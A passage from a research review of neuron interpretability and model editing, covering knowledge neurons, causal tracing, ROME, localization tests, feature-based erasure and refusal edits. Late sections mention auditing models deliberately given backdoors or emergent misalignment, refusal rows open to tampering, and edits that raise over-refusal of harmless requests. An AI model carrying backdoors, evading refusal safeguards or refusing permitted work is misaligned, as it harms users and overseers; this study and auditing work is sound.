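Goodfire's 7.8% also leaves out a shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues didn't prune. When inneratom-ai included this expert in the count, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together was more efficient and needed 12%.

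The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly similar tokens to an expert, a neuron there can seem selective because it receives few others. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as grouping them with the router did. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the router's choice depends much less on the token.

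These results are a serious problem for anyone who hopes to read everything a large model does on a token. Even if 97% of the 286,000 neurons were easy to understand, about 8,600 would not be. But the study measured how many neurons matter and didn't examine what they mean, so it doesn't contradict Cammarata's claim that most have one main function. The group plans to study that claim separately. The test is also somewhat stricter for larger models, because they usually start with a lower loss, which makes the fixed 2.9% allowance smaller in absolute terms.

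### Which texts make neurons look readable?

All these results depend on the text that researchers run through the model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong post, asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used. People want interpretability mostly for unexpected behavior, so success on familiar text may be weak evidence about the cases that matter. The post suggests testing on random words, strings that trigger strange behavior, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

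It also proposes reading the prompt as a simple baseline, which an explanation should beat at predicting the model's behavior. The Texas circuit arguably passes, because the prompt never mentions Texas and suppressing the Texas neurons changes the answer in a way that suggests the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. Describing a neuron as "Colorado" when it fires on the word "Colorado" adds much less to what a reader could learn from the prompt.

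testingthewaters presents no experiment in which neuron descriptions fail on the harder texts. But the concern is reasonable, given how much descriptions of BERT's units changed between Quora questions and Wikipedia. The circuits that Arora and colleagues traced also end in short, easily checked answers such as a verb, a capital or a sum. They don't explain how a model writes a long argument or decides to deceive someone, and nobody should assume that the same methods would work there with a few hundred neurons.

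### Readable neurons can still be hard to edit

The evidence suggests that neurons in current language models are much more readable than researchers thought in 2023. The best support comes from Arora and colleagues, who compared neurons directly with SAE features and tested both on the original model. Cammarata's 90% figure is less certain, and the claim that superposition was a mistake goes beyond the evidence. Someone editing a model also needs the edit to involve few units and to have predictable effects.

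An edit is riskier when it changes many neurons, even if nearly all of them are clean. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were clean, in the sense that they were not arbitrary mixtures. If an edit changes 50 neurons and each independently has a 97% chance of being clean, the chance that all 50 are is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. With 200 neurons, it is about 0.2%. Real neurons aren't independent, and a mixed neuron won't always cause visible damage, but an editor can't assume that a large edit is safe because the average neuron is readable.

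Even a perfectly clean neuron can be the wrong one to change. Suppose someone deletes the John neuron to make a model know less about hacking tools. This could also make the model worse at naming the author of the Gospel. The neuron's simple output, "add *John*", makes it easy to understand but also useful in unrelated contexts, so deleting it is a poor way to edit hacking knowledge.

The strength of a change can matter as much as its direction. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that makes a model perform a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each made the model perform their own task, but made it perform an unrelated task when added together. These vectors came from a deliberate search, so ordinary neurons may be more predictable. But the result shows that a label such as "raises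 *John*" can be right at normal activations and wrong at five times that level, and that testing two neurons separately may not reveal what happens when an edit changes both.

Neurons may still be useful for less demanding work. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report promising results in detecting harmful text, steering models and auditing them for hidden behaviors. A detector can tolerate a neuron that also fires on something else, because a person or another system can check what it flags, whereas an edit applies its change every time without that check.

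The "say a capital" neuron is the clearest example of the difference. It has a readable role, and changing its activation has a consistent effect across many questions. But changing this neuron can't correct the capital of just one state, because the model uses it for the other states too.

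## Does knowing where a behavior sits tell you where to edit?

Someone who wants to correct a model's answer has to choose which of its weights to change. The obvious way to choose is to find the part of the network responsible for the answer, which researchers call localization. Neuron descriptions are a poor guide to it, since the neurons that Huang and colleagues chose by description in GPT-2 XL mostly did no better than random ones. Methods that measure how much each part affects the answer should work much better. But even a correct measurement of where a model carries a fact may not be enough to determine which layer to edit.

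### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched BERT for the neurons behind individual facts. They gave the model prompts with the answer missing, such as "The capital of Ireland is", and scored every MLP neuron by integrated gradients:

score = ā × (average slope of P as the activation rises from 0 to ā)

Here ā is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and P is the probability of the right answer. By basic calculus, the score equals the amount by which P would fall if this one neuron were set to zero.

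A neuron can score highly because of a prompt's wording rather than the fact it expresses. "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" therefore repeated the search with about nine phrasings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them. It adjusted the cutoff to leave two to five neurons per fact, averaging 4.1. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none.

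Setting the neurons attributed to a fact to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. The doubling result is better evidence than the zeroing result, because the score used to choose the neurons already measures the effect of zeroing each one.

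To edit a fact, Dai and colleagues changed the output vectors of about four neurons. They subtracted the embedding of the old answer from each vector and added eight times the embedding of the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they edited random neurons. So the location mattered, but about two-thirds of the edits failed.

### Causal tracing

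In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the layers involved in recalling a fact, rather than individual neurons. Their method, causal tracing, hides the subject of the fact from the model and tests which internal states, when restored, bring back the right answer.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and should answer "Seattle". The tester records the state at every token and layer.
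2. In the corrupted run, the tester adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, so the model can no longer tell what the subject is and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the restored run, the tester repeats the corrupted run but puts back the clean state at one token and layer.

The tracing effect of a state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If the noise lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring one state raises it to 0.5, the effect is 0.4, or half of the drop.

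Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer-15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

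### The ROME edit

They tested this idea by rewriting facts in a single MLP layer with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the layer's output matrix W as a memory. W has one column for each neuron, which is that neuron's output vector. The activations of all the layer's neurons together act as a key, and multiplying W by this key gives the value that the layer adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME replaces W with W′:

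W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − W k\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*)

- k\* is the key for the subject. It is the list of the layer's activations at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the name.
- v\* is the new value. An optimizer searches for a layer output that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes how it continues "Space Needle is a".
- v\* − W k\* is the gap between the value the editor wants and the one the layer currently gives.
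- C records how strongly the layer's neurons fire, alone and together, on a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse makes the edit rely less on activation patterns that are common in ordinary text.
- Λ is the gap, scaled so that W′ k\* equals v\* exactly.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and outputs a single number, with W = (2, 1) and k\* = (1, 1). Its current output is 3, and the editor wants 7. Suppose also that on ordinary text the first neuron's average squared activation is 1, the second's is 3, and the two are never active together. Then C⁻¹k\* is (1, 1/3) and Λ is 4 / (4/3) = 3. The edit adds (3, 1) to W, which gives W′ = (5, 2) and an output of 7. The second neuron's weight changes less because that neuron is more active on ordinary text. But the edit also changes the output for another subject with the key (0, 1), from 1 to 2.

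The change is called rank-one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. It can alter the output vectors of thousands of neurons at once, and the editor doesn't need to know what any of them represents.

Meng and colleagues compared editing methods on CounterFact, their dataset of false facts to insert into a model. The table shows how often an edit made the new answer more likely than the old one, and how often the old answer stayed more likely for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

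| Method, on GPT-2 XL | New answer wins | New answer wins when rephrased | Similar subjects keep old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also tested ROME at every combination of layer and token position. ROME worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, where the tracing effects were also strongest. The paper presents this as confirmation that the model stores facts there.

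### Tracing didn't predict which edits would work

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether tracing also predicts how well individual edits work. In GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, they found that tracing effects for many facts peaked well outside the layers people usually edit. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit to layer 6 should work best on facts with a strong tracing effect there.

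They used 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each at nine different layers. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

P is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.75.

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where the tracing effect was larger. In most layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, while the tracing effect explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added almost nothing to what the layer already explained.

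Tracing had little variation to explain in these results, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. But tracing also predicted scores poorly where they varied for reasons other than the choice of layer. For rephrased prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset and for a localization method that sets states to zero.

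Inserting a false fact may be the wrong task, since tracing finds where the true one is. They therefore tried four other tasks, using ROME, a related method called MEMIT that spreads the edit over several layers, and two kinds of fine-tuning. In their example, the prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" and the right answer is "Spain". The last column shows the largest increase in explained variance from tracing with any of the four methods.

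| Task | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make the answer from the corrupted run more likely | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely although noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

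Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same set-up as causal tracing and has little practical use. It is more surprising that tracing failed to help with erasure, because knowing where a fact is should help someone remove it. The results were similar for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so the spread of most facts across layers doesn't fully explain the problem.

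Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model adds in others. Suppose layers 10, 11 and 12 each add 1 to the score of "Seattle". Tracing can correctly identify these layers as important, but an edit that makes layer 5 add 4 to the score of "Paris" will still change the answer unless later layers counteract it. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. If so, tracing may show where a fact ended up during training without ruling out other places to edit.

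Many researchers test a claim about location by editing there and seeing whether the behavior changes. According to Hase and colleagues, a successful edit on its own leaves three things open:

- whether edits work better where the localization method finds a stronger effect
- whether changing that part is necessary to get the new behavior
- whether that part is the best one to edit

They still see some use in causal tracing, because it drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, which is on average the best token position for ROME. They also caution that they tested only short factual prompts in English and models with up to 6 billion parameters.

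### Edits at random places can work just as well

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked instead whether a very successful edit shows that the behavior is located where the edit was made. They started from an earlier method for making Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, more truthful. The method trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output.

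They first compared these heads with 16 random ones, repeating the random choice 16 times. The chosen heads worked much better, but the comparison was not a fair test of whether truthfulness is located there. The method calculates each head's vector from the same activations that the probe uses, so a head with a poor probe probably also gets a poor vector. The random heads may have done worse because of bad edits, even if their locations were fine.

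To make the comparison fair, Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The training data paired true and false answers to the same questions, and the training made the true ones relatively more likely. The edit changes a layer's output to the residual stream as follows:

new output = old output + (a · o) W b

The vector o lists the outputs of all the heads in that layer, and the matrix W maps them into the residual stream. Training adjusts the vectors a and b, but b can be nonzero only for the chosen heads. The product a · o sets the edit's strength on each input, and b sets its direction.

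Training these edits at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training them at all the heads, but training them at sets of 16 random heads often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then trained edits at 24 single heads picked at random. Five of these edits matched training across all the heads, and probes were not accurate at any of those five heads. Truthfulness can't be located specifically in each of five different heads, so even a nearly perfect edit at one head is little evidence that the behavior is located there.

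Each single-head edit writes through one head, but a · o reads from every head in the layer, so the edit is less confined than it sounds. The benchmark that Wang and Veitch call fine-tuning the entire model also changes only the W matrices. The comparison between chosen and random heads is still fair, because both had the same advantages. The comparison covers only one model and one behavior, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit doesn't prove localization.

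The chosen heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model compares fixed answers instead of writing its own. They may therefore affect how the model judges a statement more than what it writes.

A fair test of whether location matters needs to include edits at random locations, trained for the same amount. Without this control, a researcher can credit the location for an improvement that came from the edit itself. Dai and colleagues compared their neurons with random ones, but applied the same fixed formula to both, so their experiment doesn't show how well a trained edit to random neurons could have worked.

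### Grammar in two neurons

Another way to test the idea of knowledge neurons is to apply the same methods to something other than factual knowledge. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, searched BERT for the neurons behind the grammatical rule that "this" and "that" go with singular nouns and "these" and "those" with plural ones. Using Dai and colleagues' scoring method, they found two neurons. The method identified one for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and the other for 93% of nouns paired with "this" and 75% of nouns paired with "that".

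Setting the plural neuron to zero made "these" and "those" less likely, along with plural words that were not part of the search, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but appears more often with plural ones. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

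The effect was also too weak to control the model's output. Ablating the neurons changed the model's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases. The shifts in probability alone would make the edit look much more effective.

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME. After an edit changed Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that MLP layers store patterns of word use rather than knowledge, and that the knowledge-neuron thesis is "at best, an oversimplification".

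The reversed sentence is a demanding test, and Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that ROME edits work in only one direction. The failure on a synonym is more damaging, because the edited fact should not depend on the exact name of the problem. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports a similar weakness, in that adding "not" to a prompt barely changed an edited model's answer. Someone who tests an edit only with the original wording could easily miss such failures.

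### A better account of the mechanism can help

Niu and colleagues disagree with Hase and colleagues' suggestion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help people change it. They think existing methods give too simple an account, and that people editing a model need to understand the whole circuit, including attention.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence for this view in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They distinguish two stages in how a model answers a question such as which sport an athlete plays. Early MLP layers look up the sport and add it to the residual stream at the athlete's name. Later parts of the model extract it and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing measures effects on the final answer, so they expected it to favor the later stage. An edit there could hide the fact without removing it.

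They therefore trained probes to read the sport from each layer and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They fine-tuned only those layers, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to make the models associate the athletes with different sports. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of weights chosen by causal tracing or at random. They also fine-tuned random MLP layers, all the MLP layers and the entire model.

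Edits to the lookup layers carried over to multiple-choice questions far better than the other edits did, and they were harder to undo. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes. Models edited at the locations chosen by causal tracing then recovered up to 63% of the original answers for the other half, while models edited in the lookup layers recovered only about 20%. In the models edited using causal tracing, probes could still read almost every athlete's original sport from the early layers.

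This is consistent with the earlier results, since Guo and colleagues also found that causal tracing often did no better than updating the whole model. Hase and colleagues mainly tested whether the model gives the new answer, which an edit in many places can achieve. Guo and colleagues tested whether the old information was gone, and the location of the edit mattered much more for that. But when they changed the sport of every basketball player at once, most locations performed about equally well. Their relearning test was informative for only one task, because in the others the models relearned the original answers too easily or hardly at all.

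### The right location can move during training

Fine-tuning changes the network, so the parts that matter before training may not be the ones that matter afterwards. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) located the 800 weight matrices most important for a task in Mistral-7B and trained only those. This worked better than training the entire model. But training 800 random matrices, with the same mix of attention and MLP, worked about as well as training the selected ones, so the benefit seems to have come from training fewer weights rather than from choosing the right ones.

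Training all the weights shifted which parts of the model were responsible for a task, especially in attention. MLP layers were more stable, which may explain why localization helps more with facts than with skills. Even for facts, the advantage over random matrices was small. In a test of removing biological knowledge, training the located matrices made the model wrong on 73.6% of the targeted questions, compared with 71.6% for random matrices and 68.5% for the whole model. For a copying skill that depends mostly on attention, located and random matrices were almost equal, at 95.5% and 95.2%.

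Chen and colleagues got much better results on arithmetic when they first trained the whole model, located the important matrices in the trained version, and then started again, training only those matrices. This supports their explanation that localization is ordinarily done too early. The method saves little work, since the editor has to do the full training first. Chen and colleagues hope that researchers will learn to predict from the original model which matrices will be important after training.

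### Predicting success before an edit

Tracing can sometimes identify layers that are good to edit on average, even if it can't identify the best layer for a particular fact. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested this in models that fill in missing tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They moved an edit across the layers and compared its success at each position with the tracing effect there. In one model, LLaDA, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the tracing effects fell after the early-to-middle layers, but editing success did not follow the same pattern. Someone editing a new model can't tell in advance which case applies, so Park and Jo chose the layers by trying edits and measuring the results.

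Choosing the right layer was not enough to make every edit work. Edits to one-token answers worked well, but edits to longer answers often failed because the method had optimized them only for a prompt with the whole answer missing. While writing "Inter Miami", the model also has to handle a state in which it has filled in only one of the two words. Including such partly filled answers in the optimization fixed much of the problem without changing where the edit was made.

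*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used records of when human supervisors had stepped in to correct AI agents. It looked for a way to predict, before any training, whether a localized edit would work better than training the model to imitate the corrections. None of the low-compute measurements it tried could predict this across five families of models. In one case, the outcome even differed between two random seeds of the same model.

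## What do edits change, and what do they damage?

Because no measurement of location reliably predicts which edit will work, editors have to judge an edit by its results. Most studies report at least three scores. Take an edit from *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that changes the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English:

- Edit success, also called reliability, is how often the model gives the new answer to the prompt the editor used, "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is".
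- Generality is how often it gives the new answer to other wordings, such as "At home, Danielle Darrieux grew up speaking".
- Locality is how often its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Another French actress should still speak French.

An edit can score high on edit success and generality even if it damages the model. If the edit is meant to change an answer to "English", a model that answers "English" to everything would get perfect scores on both. High scores are even easier to get when erasing a fact, because the edit succeeds whenever the model no longer gives the right answer, even if it writes gibberish. Researchers therefore often measure perplexity too, which shows how well the model predicts ordinary text. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gives every actual next token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10.

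### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

One of the best results for readable units comes from a classifier that had learned the wrong cue. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It identified the profession correctly 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched gender (professor for men, nurse for women) 87.4% of the time.

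Those two numbers are enough to work out how it treated people who didn't fit the pattern. Let A be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and B its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. In the second group, every wrong answer about the profession matches the gender, so:

(A + B) / 2 = 61.9%

(A + 100% − B) / 2 = 87.4%

This gives the classifier an accuracy of about 99% on people who fit the pattern (A) and about 25% on everyone else (B), where random guessing would give 50%.

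To repair it, Marks and colleagues used a procedure they call SHIFT:

1. Find the sparse autoencoder features that contribute most to the classifier's answers on its training data. There were 67.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature and the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is ablated, and judge whether the feature has anything to do with the profession. They judged 55 irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women in women's biographies.
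3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

The table compares SHIFT with several alternatives. A classifier that ignores gender would match it 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Right about profession | Matches gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
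| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

By the same calculation as before, SHIFT without further training raised accuracy on female professors and male nurses from about 25% to 85%, but lowered it on male professors and female nurses from about 99% to 93%, because gender had been helping the classifier identify their professions. Further training recovered some of that loss.

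The human judgments matched a selection that used the balanced labels, which the judges never saw, and did better on the worst group. SHIFT also beat the concept bottleneck probe, a classifier that sees only how closely an input's activations match a list of concept vectors. But an ordinary classifier trained on balanced labels, shown in the last row, did about as well as the best version of SHIFT, so someone who has those labels can skip the features. SHIFT is useful for people who lack such data or don't know which wrong cue to look for.

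The comparison with neurons is less informative than it looks. Marks and colleagues stopped having people judge neurons because almost none made sense. But they used "neuron" to mean any coordinate of a vector inside the model, and Arora and colleagues later got much better results with hidden MLP neurons. Nobody has shown that a person couldn't do the same job with hidden MLP neurons.

The experiment also used only one pair of professions and a tiny model. SAEBench's Spurious Correlation Removal test judges autoencoders by a similar repair, and Chanin advised against relying on that test. A successful repair is good evidence that the classifier was fixed, but only weakly supports the claim that the features used are the right ones.

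### Erasing private facts

SHIFT's ablations happen while the model runs, but removing private information from a model that other people will download requires changing the weights. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of doing this. They taught two Gemma 2 models 1,500 invented facts, such as Alice's Social Security number, with six wordings of each question. They then tried to erase these facts by setting weights in the MLP layers' output matrices to zero.

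The neuron method finds the neurons associated with a fact, as in the work on knowledge neurons, and zeroes each one's entire output vector. FeatureErase, the proposed alternative, starts from the sparse autoencoder features associated with the fact. It uses the autoencoder to translate each feature into a pattern over the model's activations, and zeroes only the weights at positions where that pattern is strong.

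| Model and method | Edit success | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B, FeatureErase | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FeatureErase | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

FeatureErase did better than the neuron edit on every measure, and it changed perplexity only about a third as much. The biggest difference was in generality. After the neuron edit, the smaller model still revealed the private fact in 75% of cases when asked in different words, so the edit had mostly protected the fact against one phrasing of the question.

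Neither method erases private data, such as Social Security numbers, reliably enough to protect it. After FeatureErase, the smaller model still answered about a fifth of the original questions correctly and got 40% of the unrelated ones wrong. The locality score counts correct answers to unrelated questions, not unchanged answers, so the model may have gotten some of them wrong before the edit. That could also explain an unexpected result for the neuron method, after which the model still answered 75% of the reworded private questions correctly but only 19% of the unrelated ones. The models had just been trained on the private facts and may have known the unrelated ones less well before the edit.

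The erasure experiment compares features only with neurons, not with the obvious alternative of fine-tuning the model to stop giving these answers, which might do better or worse. FeatureErase also can't replace a fact with a new one, because Chen and colleagues have no method for working out which new weights would produce a desired change in features. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) also reports that editing weights through features removes concepts more precisely and reliably. The evidence therefore supports using features to delete knowledge more than using them to correct it.

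### Installing refusals by removing neurons

Deleting part of a model can also add a behavior, if the deleted part was suppressing it. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) made chat models refuse more harmful requests by zeroing rows of their weight matrices. Each row holds the weights that produce one number in a layer's output. In Llama-3.1-8B, more than three-quarters of the rows that one method ranked highest were gate vectors or second input vectors of MLP neurons. Zeroing either vector switches the neuron off.

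They took 64 pairs of harmful requests and similar harmless ones, and used attribution to estimate how much each row pushed the model toward openings like "Sure" and away from openings like "I must decline". They ranked the rows in each layer from 0 to 1 and computed:

score = (rank on harmful requests − rank on harmless requests) − λ × (rank for predicting ordinary text)

Suppose λ is 0.5. A row with ranks of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.40 scores 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45, which makes it a good candidate for removal. A row with ranks of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.90 scores 0.02 − 0.45 = −0.43. It is a poor candidate because it pushes toward compliance on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and the model needs it for other tasks.

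As a control, they zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer. The table gives the results for one attribution method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Type of request | Rows zeroed | Refused, chosen rows | Refused, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

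The choice of rows clearly matters. This control is fairer than many because it makes the same edit in a different location. But the gap between the two results is larger than the improvement from the edit. The unedited model already refused 48.8% of the hate requests. Editing the chosen rows raised that rate by about 33 points, while editing random rows lowered it by about 21.

For hate and crime, the edited models refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests, and perplexity rose by only 2 to 4. But Eswar and colleagues also tested the models on a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful, where the refusal rate rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Accuracy on grade-school math problems fell by 22 to 34 points. Editing 10% of rows, which the medical and legal refusals needed, reduced math accuracy to zero and lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens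 of subjects, by about 45 points.

The refusals seem to be real, since refusals of hate and crime also rose to between 76% and 98% on a separate benchmark covering 45 categories of harm. That benchmark helps because the edit could have taught the model only to open with an apology. The method chose rows by their effect on the first words of an answer, and the classifier that counted refusals is sensitive to similar phrases. The reported rates are somewhat optimistic because the settings for each edit were the best of 36.

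Eswar and colleagues label the edited models "not for deployment" and didn't test whether a system prompt or ordinary fine-tuning would produce the same refusals with less damage. With losses this large in arithmetic, a plain instruction to refuse such requests would be hard to beat.

### Different neurons, same refusals

Two attribution methods, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP, a relative of the RelP method), selected almost entirely different rows, and both sets worked. Eswar and colleagues compared the top 1% of rows from each method using the Jaccard index, the number of rows on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index was only 3% to 6%. At 5%, two lists of 1,000 rows would share about 95.

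So a list of rows that installs refusal is only one of many that would work. This also means that someone who protects one set of rows from tampering has no reason to think the other sets are safe.

A method that gives the same ranking every time is not necessarily trustworthy. To test this, Eswar and colleagues ranked the rows of Llama-3.1-8B by general importance, first using 8 samples of text and then using 128. They zeroed the 30% of rows that each method ranked least important, which should leave the model mostly intact if the ranking is good.

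| Ranking method | Correlation between the two rankings | Perplexity after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda (weights × activations) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| LRP and integrated gradients combined | 0.945 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |

Edits based on the two most stable rankings destroyed the model. Average activation is easy to measure accurately, so its ranking barely changes with more data, but it doesn't measure importance. Choosing a ranking for its stability would have made the model less safe, because using average activation to choose rows for the refusal edit reduced refusals of hate requests from 48.8% to 12.4%.

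Someone editing a model also can't assume that the attribution method that did better on one model will do better on another. Integrated gradients beat the other method in nine of ten comparisons on two small Llama models, but the two methods split the comparisons evenly on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

### Neurons as steering vectors and as evidence

All of these edits remove something, but Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to add something, by steering the model with a neuron's output vector. Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on what activates them and what they write to the residual stream. In open-weight models, these vectors steered about as well as trained methods, without needing labeled examples or a second network.

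Matching trained methods is a modest standard, since plain prompting easily beat feature steering in Arad and colleagues' tests. For detecting harmful text, Shone and Dunlap's neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labeled examples. The trade-off is much the same as in the profession experiment, with readable units most useful to someone who has no labels.

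Choosing the right unit remains difficult. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, describes 10 groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature changes the model's answer to a given prompt. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all seem to be about blue, judging only by the tokens they promote most. But the texts that activate one of them, and the later features it influences, are not specific to blue. Someone editing the model who chose a feature by its description alone would have at best a one-in-three chance of picking the one that changes the answer.

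Neurons also helped to show what other people's training had done to a model. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They worked with models that researchers had deliberately given a hidden problem:

- a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a certain trigger appears
- emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes the model behave badly in general
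- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they never mention it

The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors, and some of the auditing methods work from the weights alone. Fine-tuning also reused functions that neurons had acquired during pretraining, so descriptions written for the original model can still be useful to auditors afterward.

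### Edits that ignore the word "not"

The standard scores for edited facts cover questions that should get the new answer and unrelated questions, but rarely closely related questions to which the new answer is wrong. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* created such questions by adding "not" to the prompt. It tested nine recent methods on four datasets with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. All nine are based on ROME's approach of finding a decisive layer and token and editing there. Their performance on the negated prompts collapsed on all four datasets.

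It then tried the reverse, and made edits with negated sentences. In the Darrieux example, the result was the same in all four combinations:

| Sentence used for the edit | Test prompt | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Her mother language is English | Her mother language is | English |
| Her mother language is English | Her mother language is not | English |
| Her mother language is not English | Her mother language is not | English |
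| Her mother language is not English | Her mother language is | English |

This happens because these methods change what one layer writes at the last token of the subject's name, "Darrieux". A language model processes text from left to right, so its state at that token is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The edit therefore adds the same vector in both cases. Later layers would have to combine this vector with the word "not", and the edit's objective doesn't measure whether they do so correctly.

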